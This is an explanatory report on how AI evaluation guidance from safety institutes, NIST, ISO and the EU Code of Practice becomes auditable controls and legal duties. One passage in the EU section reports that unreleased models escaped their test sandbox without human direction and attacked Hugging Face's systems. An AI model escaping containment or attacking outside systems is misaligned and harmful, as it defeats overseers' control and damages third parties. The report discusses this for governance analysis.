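# How government AI evaluation guidance is turned into auditable controls

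## Background: from a test of a model to a check on an organisation

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models or publish guidance on how to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The institutes' guidance covers how to design an evaluation (a test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions), how to run it and how to report the result. Most of this guidance is voluntary, so a company can agree with it without changing its practices.

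Companies, auditors and standards bodies therefore turn parts of the guidance into controls. A control is a measure that an organisation commits to, assigns to an owner and records, so that someone else can check whether it is in place and works. An institute's test evaluates a model, while an audit of controls mostly examines the people and procedures around the model, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

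### The chain from guidance to certificate

Fire safety in an office building follows the same path and is easier to picture. The fire service publishes guidance, in this case a leaflet advising that fire doors should close on their own. The guidance becomes a requirement when a law, a lease or an insurance policy obliges a named party, such as the building's owner, to keep the doors working. The owner then writes a control under which the caretaker opens every fire door on the first Monday of each month, lets go, and logs whether it shut. The log and the repair invoices for doors that stayed open are evidence. An auditor compares the log with the invoices and tries a few doors. If an outside body is satisfied, it may issue a certificate, a written statement that the fire arrangements meet a named standard.

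Now the AI case. A developer wants to know how often its model gives harmful help to people who ask how to break into computers. The evaluation team puts 1,000 such requests to the model. Nobody has time to read 1,000 answers, so a second model, the automated grader, marks each one harmful or harmless. The grader can be wrong, and the usual advice is to check it against human judgement. One way that advice could travel down the chain, with invented numbers:

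| Link | For the automated grader | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Check automated graders against human judgement. | An institute |
| Requirement | The supplier shall validate any automated grader against human judgement before relying on its results. | A customer, in a contract |
| Control | Before each release, two people mark 200 answers without seeing the grader's marks. If agreement falls below a level fixed in advance, the team discards the grades. The head of evaluations owns the step. | The developer |
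| Evidence | The 200 answers, all the marks, the agreement figure, the dated sign-off | The evaluation team |
| Audit | Pick two past releases, recompute the agreement, confirm that the sign-off came before the release. | An internal or outside auditor |
| Certificate | A statement that the developer's AI management system meets a standard | A certification body |

The wording becomes more specific with each row. "Check" could mean many things, but the third row specifies two people, 200 answers and a threshold, all figures chosen by the developer rather than the institute. The certificate in the last row covers the organisation rather than this grader or model, because an AI management system is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Many controls never lead to a certificate, and a customer may accept the evidence alone.

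### Model, evaluation, organisation

An auditor reviewing an AI product may be checking how the model behaves, how well somebody ran the evaluation, or whether the organisation has working processes. Frameworks tend to list these together. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has an item on each. Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. Measure 2.13 calls for the organisation to evaluate and document how effective its metrics and test processes are. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication, which a company could have without ever running a good test.

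An evaluation can pass its control and still be poor. Suppose careful readers would call 40 of the 1,000 answers harmful, and the grader catches 10 of those with no false alarms. The developer reports that 1 per cent of answers are harmful, when the true figure is 4 per cent. Yet the grader and the readers agree on 970 of the 1,000 answers, so the evaluation passes a control that requires 95 per cent agreement. The team did the check, logged it and signed it, so an auditor who looks only at the process will find nothing wrong, even though the grader missed three quarters of the harmful answers.

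A model's safety, the quality of its evaluation and the organisation's compliance can vary independently. An excellent evaluation may show that a model is dangerous. A broken grader that marks every response harmless will, by luck, give the right verdict on a model that refuses every request. A small research group can produce excellent measurements but fail Govern 2.1 because it has no written roles.

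The first kind of check has a further gap, between the model and the system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the instructions, filters and tools around it. Customers use the system, so a buyer may learn rather little about the product from a sound result for the model alone. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British institute AISI, summarises talks among ten members of an international network. The members agree that evaluators should test systems, but have not yet agreed on how.

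Process checks are still useful because a process, if people follow it, also applies to the next version of a model, while a test of behaviour covers only one version on one date. This is the main reason to audit organisations.

### The institutes and their names

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of these institutes to a taskforce that the British government set up in April 2023, renamed in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute soon after. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. The paper groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, which feed into research, standards and international cooperation. Their resources differed widely. The British institute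 had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute planned to draw on other institutes' research and evaluations instead of doing its own research and development.

Without regulatory powers, an institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government helps an institute get that consent, since a company that refuses may invite stronger enforcement later. The exception is the EU AI Office, which does much of the same evaluation work but also regulates the AI market across the European Union.

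In the United States the approach has remained voluntary through 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a presidential order in June on AI and cybersecurity did not require companies to share information about their latest models. In August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing frontier models, the most capable ones. It had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. An unreleased framework is less useful than weak guidance to anyone outside the arrangement, because they have no text from which to write controls.

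The name changes matter because they can make it harder to trace a control back to its source. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated AISI. The American one has changed twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation, but CAISI still evaluates models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

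The second change came from an executive order on vocabulary, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, not more powerful machines, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. DiMolfetta and Heckman reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026) that a State Department cable applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

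CAISI accordingly became CAISSI. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The same page announces an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, under the old name CAISI. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, although its title almost certainly dates from this autumn at the earliest. A control owner who searches federal sites for only the old or only the new term will miss documents.

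The centre's independence has come into question since its second renaming. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. This doesn't make the centre's technical advice wrong, but it affects how much weight a foreign regulator, or an auditor who has to defend a choice of criteria, will want to give the centre's name.

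The institutes' joint body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also been renamed. Nine countries and the European Union have belonged to it since its founding in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. "Safety" no longer appears in the British, American or international names, and two of them now include "measurement" or "standards".

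### The two frameworks that most mappings use

Organisations usually start with a list they already use and look for where a piece of evaluation guidance fits, rather than writing controls from scratch. Two such lists come up often.

The first is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. Map covers identifying what the system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers responding to the results. The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Each subcategory describes an outcome in one or two sentences. The outcome in Measure 2.1, for example, is that test sets, metrics and details of the testing tools are documented.

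The framework is voluntary, and users may pick the subcategories that suit them. NIST writes that the actions in it "do not constitute a checklist". It has no certificate and no common pass mark. The subcategory Measure 2.6 requires that remaining risk stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, and Map 1.5 lets the organisation set that tolerance. Two companies with the same model and the same test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and both would be following the framework. NIST is revising the text, so any crosswalk (a table that links the items of one framework to those of another) built on the 2023 numbering may need rework.

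The second is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which everyone knows by its number, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC are the two international bodies that jointly write standards for information technology. This one applies to any organisation, of whatever size, that provides or uses products or services built on AI. Clauses 1 to 3 deal with scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

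- 4, context of the organisation
- 5, leadership
- 6, planning, including risk assessment and the choice of controls
- 7, support, such as competence and documentation
- 8, operation
- 9, performance evaluation, including internal audit
- 10, improvement

The numbering matches that of ISO's other management standards, such as those on quality and security, so a company that already follows one has much of the structure in place.

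Annex A of ISO 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Mohandas, in a blog post for Women in CyberSecurity, notes that an organisation need not implement all of them. It records which ones it applies, which it leaves out and why in a Statement of Applicability. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, as *What is ISO 42001?* by the consultancy Advisera explains. The standard has also become a European one, and its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May.

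Unlike the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 is certifiable, meaning an outside body can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate. The "Performance evaluation" required by clause 9 is of the management system, so a company can satisfy it without running any new tests of a model. According to the standard's introduction, a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its role with AI systems, which is much weaker than a finding that those systems are safe.

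### Who wants controls, and why guidance is not enough for them

The general argument for controls is that people should not have to take AI on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence should support them. Those who push for controls have more specific reasons.

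A hospital that buys a triage assistant cannot rerun the supplier's evaluations. It probably lacks the staff and access, and the developer may keep the test questions secret so that future models do not train on them. The hospital can instead put a clause in the contract and ask to see the records.

An insurer has to price a risk before the policy starts and, after a loss, decide whether the policyholder kept its promises. "Two people marked 200 answers before every release" is much more useful in that dispute than "We follow the institute's guidance", because it is either true or false. Regulators have a similar need because they must prove a breach. Experts can argue at length about whether testing was "appropriate", but a missing record is hard to dispute. An authority with few technical staff can also read many more files than it can run evaluations.

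Developers have mixed motives for writing controls down. One audit may replace dozens of customer questionnaires, and the head of evaluations can cite a written control when under pressure to meet a release date. But a written control also makes it easier for other people to catch the company failing to meet it. Whoever drafts the control therefore has a standing reason to word it loosely, promising "appropriate validation", which the company can hardly fail to provide, rather than 95 per cent agreement, which it would miss at 94.

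## Deciding which guidance applies and how binding it is

Whether anyone can hold a developer to its promises, loosely worded or not, depends on how the guidance behind them reached the company.

### How advice becomes an obligation

| Route | How guidance gets in | Who can enforce it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The law sets a duty, often in open terms such as "state of the art" | A regulator or attorney general | Fines, orders to change or withdraw the product |
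| Official code of practice | The firm signs a code that the regulator accepts as a way to show compliance | The regulator, through the law behind the code | A harder job proving compliance, and fines if the firm also broke the law |
| Legal defence | A statute protects firms that follow a named framework | Nobody; the firm itself invokes it | Loss of the defence |
| Public procurement | An agency writes tests into a tender or contract | The buying agency | A lost bid, termination, damages |
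| Private contract | The customer writes a clause | The other party | Withheld payment, termination, damages |
| Published commitment | The company posts its own policy | Often nobody; sometimes a consumer-protection authority | Embarrassment, or penalties if the statement misled people |

Statutes seldom cite an institute's guidance. They set a duty in broad terms, and guidance then serves as evidence of what those terms meant at the time. Suppose a law requires state-of-the-art testing, and several institutes have for years advised developers to compare automated graders' scores with human scores. A developer that never did so will struggle to defend its testing, even though no rule mentions graders.

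A framework can also provide a legal defence. The firm has no duty to follow it, but if it can prove that it did, it may escape liability for something else it got wrong. The firm usually bears the burden of proof, so it needs to have the records before a dispute starts.

Most problems with contracts come from the drafting. "The supplier shall follow AISI guidance" leaves open which document, which version and who decides. A hospital buying a triage assistant would do better to copy the sentence it needs from the guidance into the contract and reserve a right to see the supplier's records, since otherwise it may never learn of a breach. Patients usually can't sue under the contract.

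Companies' published commitments vary a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve companies included some form of accountability, nine specified when or how often they would run evaluations, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. A company can normally rewrite its policy whenever it likes. In the United States, the main general remedy for breaking one is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive statements, which is hard to use when the policy is vaguely worded.

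### The European Union: a statute with a code beside it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products, to keep technical documentation and pass information to the firms that build on their models. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, though the article doesn't specify how many graded answers a person should check. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

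The Code of Practice supplies more of the detail. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Providers that don't sign may comply by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but they have to persuade the regulator that those means are adequate.

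The Code therefore binds indirectly. The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, and ignoring one of the Code's measures is not automatically a breach. But a signatory that ignores a measure gives up its easiest proof of compliance and shows the regulator where to look for a breach. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

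Signing the Code can commit a company to more than its own policy does. When the Commission listed the signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities. METR did not find elicitation in xAI's own policy. Meta's policy included elicitation, but Meta had not signed the Code.

#### What Appendix 3 demands

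The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to models with systemic risk. Its Appendix 3 sets out how signatories should evaluate them, and demands three qualities of the results:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. The grader that caught 10 of 40 harmful answers fails here. Its figure of 1 per cent is wrong even for the 1,000 answers in the test.
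- *External validity* means that the result holds outside the test. If all 1,000 requests are single messages in English, the result may say little about an attacker who writes in Russian or spreads one request over ten messages.
- *Reproducibility* means that another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. A developer could lose this without noticing, for example by using as its grader a hosted model that the vendor updates every few weeks.

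All three qualities appeared in earlier proposals. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) recommended them for evaluations under the AI Act, along with a fourth, portability, and observed that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of such evaluations. METR (2025) repeats the three in a template safety framework built on the Code. A company that copies the template into its own policy will still have to decide what counts as meeting them. Appendix 3 sets no agreement rate for automated graders, so the 95 per cent in the earlier example would remain the developer's own choice.

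Other parts of the appendix are easier to check. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. Their effort must match what likely misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Elicitation can include giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training.

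The appendix also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. According to a companion summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one applies when a model has already been proven comparably safe, and the other when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A signatory relying on the second exception would want a dated list of the evaluators it approached and their replies, because its claim would otherwise be impossible to check. Evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safety measures.

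#### What the Commission can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

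Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can also take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it may fine a provider that fails to comply. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are "the height" of its powers. The Act goes further than he suggests, but he has a point in practice, because Article 93 provides for a request backed by a fine. He also doubts that a restriction would matter much if people could still reach the model online.

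MLex reported in September that the Commission's first regulatory step under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies. A firm that has to answer one needs its evaluation records in order well before any formal investigation.

#### The dispute over testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Developers run many of their evaluations in that period, and these still fall under the Act if the company later sells the model. The provider must then show that it evaluated the model properly, and much of the proof will date from before the release. Some duties also start early. For example, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk.

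Models that a company tests or uses internally but has not released are a harder case. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a supposedly sealed test environment, without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar incident involving Anthropic followed. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and these incidents were unplanned.

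The Commission told MLex that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He argued that if the exemption did cover such cases, the EU would need to update the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the Act already covers an agent that escapes into the real world.

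Apollo Research, a British group that evaluates AI models, suggests that the exemption ends with the first deployment of any kind, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, the Act doesn't cover training and experiments but does cover an internal coding agent that staff use every day. The Act's definitions support this better for systems than for models. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, but the duties on models depend on placing them on the market, which normally means supplying them to someone in the course of business. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, gives Apollo's reading some support for models too. It excuses models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties.

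No court has settled this. A company with a powerful internal model would be rash to rely on the exemption and keep no evaluation records, because it would need them if the Commission disagreed or if the company later decided to sell the model.

#### High-risk systems after the Digital Omnibus

The Act has separate rules for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications and triaging emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already have their own EU safety law. These rules require testing, risk management and documentation from many companies that have never trained a general-purpose model.

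The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026)
- 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I (previously 2 August 2027)
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Apart from those public-sector systems, a system already on the market before its application date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is partly due to the late arrival of the European harmonised technical standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply. Many compliance plans written before July 2026 still carry the old dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy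 of the Act that shows which provisions changed.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, stronger powers over some AI *systems*, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep documents and appoint outside auditors. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding. Breaking a promise to have two people mark 200 answers before each release would then expose the company to fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The Office has five years from an infringement to act, so five years is a sensible minimum for such companies to keep records.

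### The United States: voluntary at the federal level, binding in some states

The federal institute, CAISI, has no comparable powers. It tests models under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST. A testing agreement can bind both sides, on confidentiality for example, without requiring the developer to pass any test.

The executive order of June 2026 follows the same approach for cyber capabilities. According to Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, federal agencies are to build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, according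 to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) from ANSI, which coordinates American voluntary standards.

An outside auditor can do little with this because the benchmark is classified and the framework itself was still unpublished as of the CBS report in September. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, objects that the process has no apparent role for independent evaluators and that outside testers have already struggled with short access periods. The process also omits models that companies never intend to release, which is much the same gap as in the European dispute, and O'Brien wants them included.

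Companies may also be under more pressure to agree to the reviews than "voluntary" suggests. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the reviews would be truly voluntary among the open questions in July. Companies that want federal contracts have an obvious reason to agree.

In October the White House and several leading companies added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but finds it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that signed it has made a public promise, and such promises are usually weakly enforced.

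#### Procurement

Federal purchasing can make guidance more binding. NIST has announced a memorandum of understanding between CAISI, as it was then called, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The memorandum supports evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to commercial AI models.

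A memorandum between two agencies does not bind a supplier. The supplier becomes bound when GSA makes a test a condition of entry or writes it into a contract. A supplier that then fails the test can lose the sale, and one that knowingly makes a false claim to have met the terms can face triple damages under the False Claims Act. A company that sells to the government should therefore look for evaluation terms in the solicitation and the contract, not in CAISI's guidance.

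#### California's SB 53

California has gone furthest in making companies' own commitments legally binding. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text METR quotes, these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

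If a developer commits in its framework to having two people mark 200 answers before each release, skipping that step is a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

California's law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, which strengthens the incentive to write it vaguely. The European Code is stricter, and its Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a company is subject to both, a framework specific enough for the Code also gives California's attorney general specific commitments to enforce.

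Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The closest case is New York, whose amended RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

#### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a company accused of breaking the law could raise a defence if it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. This gave voluntary frameworks legal value without making them compulsory. Colorado has since repealed the defence. The controls may still be useful to a company that adopted either framework mainly to qualify for it, but the company can no longer rely on them for this defence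 in a Colorado court.

Texas has a narrower version in a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the defendant also substantially complies with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI or another recognised framework. The protection can also apply if the violation is uncovered by testing or by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A log of failed checks may therefore help a company more in court than a file in which every check passed.

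### The United Kingdom: expertise without compulsion

Britain's institute has perhaps the widest technical influence of any such body, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile that position can be. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. British law did not require the developers to provide access, so the institute could only wait until it was restored 17 days later.

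In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Those standards would be voluntary until a law or contract referred to them, so a British control owner who cites the institute today is describing a voluntary control.

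The government is considering legislation in one area, the reporting of AI incidents. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it created no duty to report them.

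Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set requirements for the firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure. Procurement could move faster, since a public buyer can already write an evaluation clause into its next contract.

### Working out what binds a firm today

A firm can sort its documents by answering these questions in order.

1. **What does the firm do?** Training a general-purpose model, building a product on somebody else's and using a finished product carry different duties. A firm that adapts another company's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines put the line, as a rough guide, at one third of the computing power used to train the original.
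2. **Where does it sell or use the model or product?** The AI Act applies to a provider that sells into the EU, wherever its headquarters are. For American states, check the size thresholds too, because SB 53's main duties leave out almost every company.
3. **Is each law in force for this product?** Write down the date and the official text that gives it. Drafts bind nobody: NIST's draft on measuring how much AI increases people's abilities, for instance, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.
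4. **What has the firm signed?** This covers the Code of Practice, the Joint Commitment and any agreement with an institute. Note for each whether a law stands behind it.
5. **What do its customers' contracts require?** Search them for the names of frameworks and institutes, old and new, and for phrases such as "industry best practice".
6. **What has it told the public?** Include safety policies, model reports and sales material.

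Anything left over is optional. The firm may still adopt it, and should record it as its own choice so that an auditor doesn't test it as law. Three invented firms show how far the answers can differ as of early December 2026:

| Firm | What binds it now | What does not yet | Must it check its grader against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian developer with $5 billion in revenue that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and signed the Code | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, with the Code as its proof; its own framework, through SB 53; its contracts | New York's RAISE Act; CAISSI's guidance | Probably, to show internal validity; certainly, if its own framework says so |
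| A British company that builds an emergency triage assistant on that model and sells it to hospitals in Leeds and Lyon | Its contracts; medical-device law where it applies | The AI Act's high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027; any standard based on the British institute's work | Only if a hospital's contract requires it |
| A Texan retailer that runs a customer-service chatbot | Texas law on prohibited uses of AI; its contract with the chatbot's supplier | NIST's framework, which it may follow to gain the defence | No, though the check could help it find a violation before the attorney general does |

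## Breaking evaluation guidance into testable statements

A firm that must check its grader against human judgment still has to work out what the check involves. The published advice is one sentence long, and an auditor can't test it until someone decides who compares what with what, when they do it, and where they keep the result. Guidance on evaluations contains dozens of such sentences. They need to be split into short statements, each with a single duty, before anyone writes a control. This takes close reading, because much of what looks like a rule is a suggestion, and some of it is still in draft.

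### Which documents are finished

NIST AI 800-2 is a guide to automated benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark, a program or another AI model does the scoring. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. NIST released it as an "initial public draft" in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It had not published a final version by early December. NIST also asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging. For a firm with a "state of the art" duty, an emerging practice is weaker evidence of what that duty requires than an established one.

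NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is a finished report on the statistics of benchmark results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues wrote it for NIST, which published it in February 2026.

In July, the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its guide to automated evaluation of large language models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first such document, intended for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are neither the developer nor the customer. The guide builds on a list of agreed practices from February, which reflected the American draft, 800-2, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It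 refers readers to 800-2 for more detail at almost every step. Because 800-2 is still a draft, it helps to note the date of the version consulted.

The newest of the four is SP 2400-801, on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Its number comes from the series NIST now uses for reports on "super intelligence", which also includes a November draft on attacks against machine learning (NIST bulletin, 2026). A search for "AI 800" will therefore miss SP 2400-801. An August draft on the TEVV-Athlon testing framework is numbered AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026).

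### The steps of an automated evaluation

The American draft and the network's document put the steps of an evaluation in the same order until the results come in. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, refers to the draft's practices by number. Practices 1.1 and 1.2 cover objectives and the choice of benchmark, 2.1 to 2.4 cover the steps from designing the test to debugging it, and 3.1 to 3.3 cover statistics, sharing data and wording claims. The example used here is a hypothetical hospital that hires an evaluator to assess the model behind an emergency triage assistant.

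The evaluator first writes down why the hospital wants the test, because the purpose affects later choices, including the scoring. The network gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may care most about finding every strong candidate and another about rejecting every weak one. A triage assistant that overlooks a heart attack does more harm than one that sends a healthy person to the front of the queue, so this evaluator would give more weight to missed emergencies than to false alarms.

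Next, the evaluator should precisely define the measurement construct, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure. The evaluator should also state what the construct excludes and measure any distinct parts separately. For example, "assigns the right level of urgency to a written description of an adult's symptoms" is more precise than "good at triage" and makes clear that the result won't cover children or telephone calls. If the assistant also has to ask follow-up questions, that skill needs its own score. The evaluator then has to consider whether the test measures what it claims to measure (construct validity) by connecting the tasks and scoring to the definition, comparing the benchmark with similar ones, and discussing its weaknesses.

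The evaluator chooses a benchmark only after that. Many public ones are ready to run in the evaluation software packages Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, the evaluator documents what it claims to measure, reads through the questions where possible, and records whether it measures the construct directly, relates to it, or predicts the outcome of interest. A medical licensing exam, for example, relates to triage but doesn't measure it directly, because exam questions, unlike patients, come with a list of possible answers. The benchmark also needs to be suitably difficult, because its scores can't distinguish good models if they all score near the top. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score may be too high. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the American draft contains a similar warning about the method as a whole: automated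 benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers that stay stable over time, and work less well for subjective or changing ones.

The network treats whether to automate the scoring as a separate decision. Evaluators who automate tend to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to measure. For example, a program can check whether the assistant chose "urgent", but can't easily check whether the explanation would frighten a patient into leaving.

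The protocol specifies which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. The network takes three design principles from the American draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. To keep results comparable, the same grader should apply the same scoring rules to every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

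Getting that best performance out of a model is called capability elicitation in the network's document and "performance optimisation" in NIST's, so a search for one term will miss the other. The evaluator tries different prompts and settings, and records what changed, why, and what effect it had. The usual mistake is to adjust the prompts on the same questions that later produce the published score, which rewards prompts that happen to fit those questions. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap:

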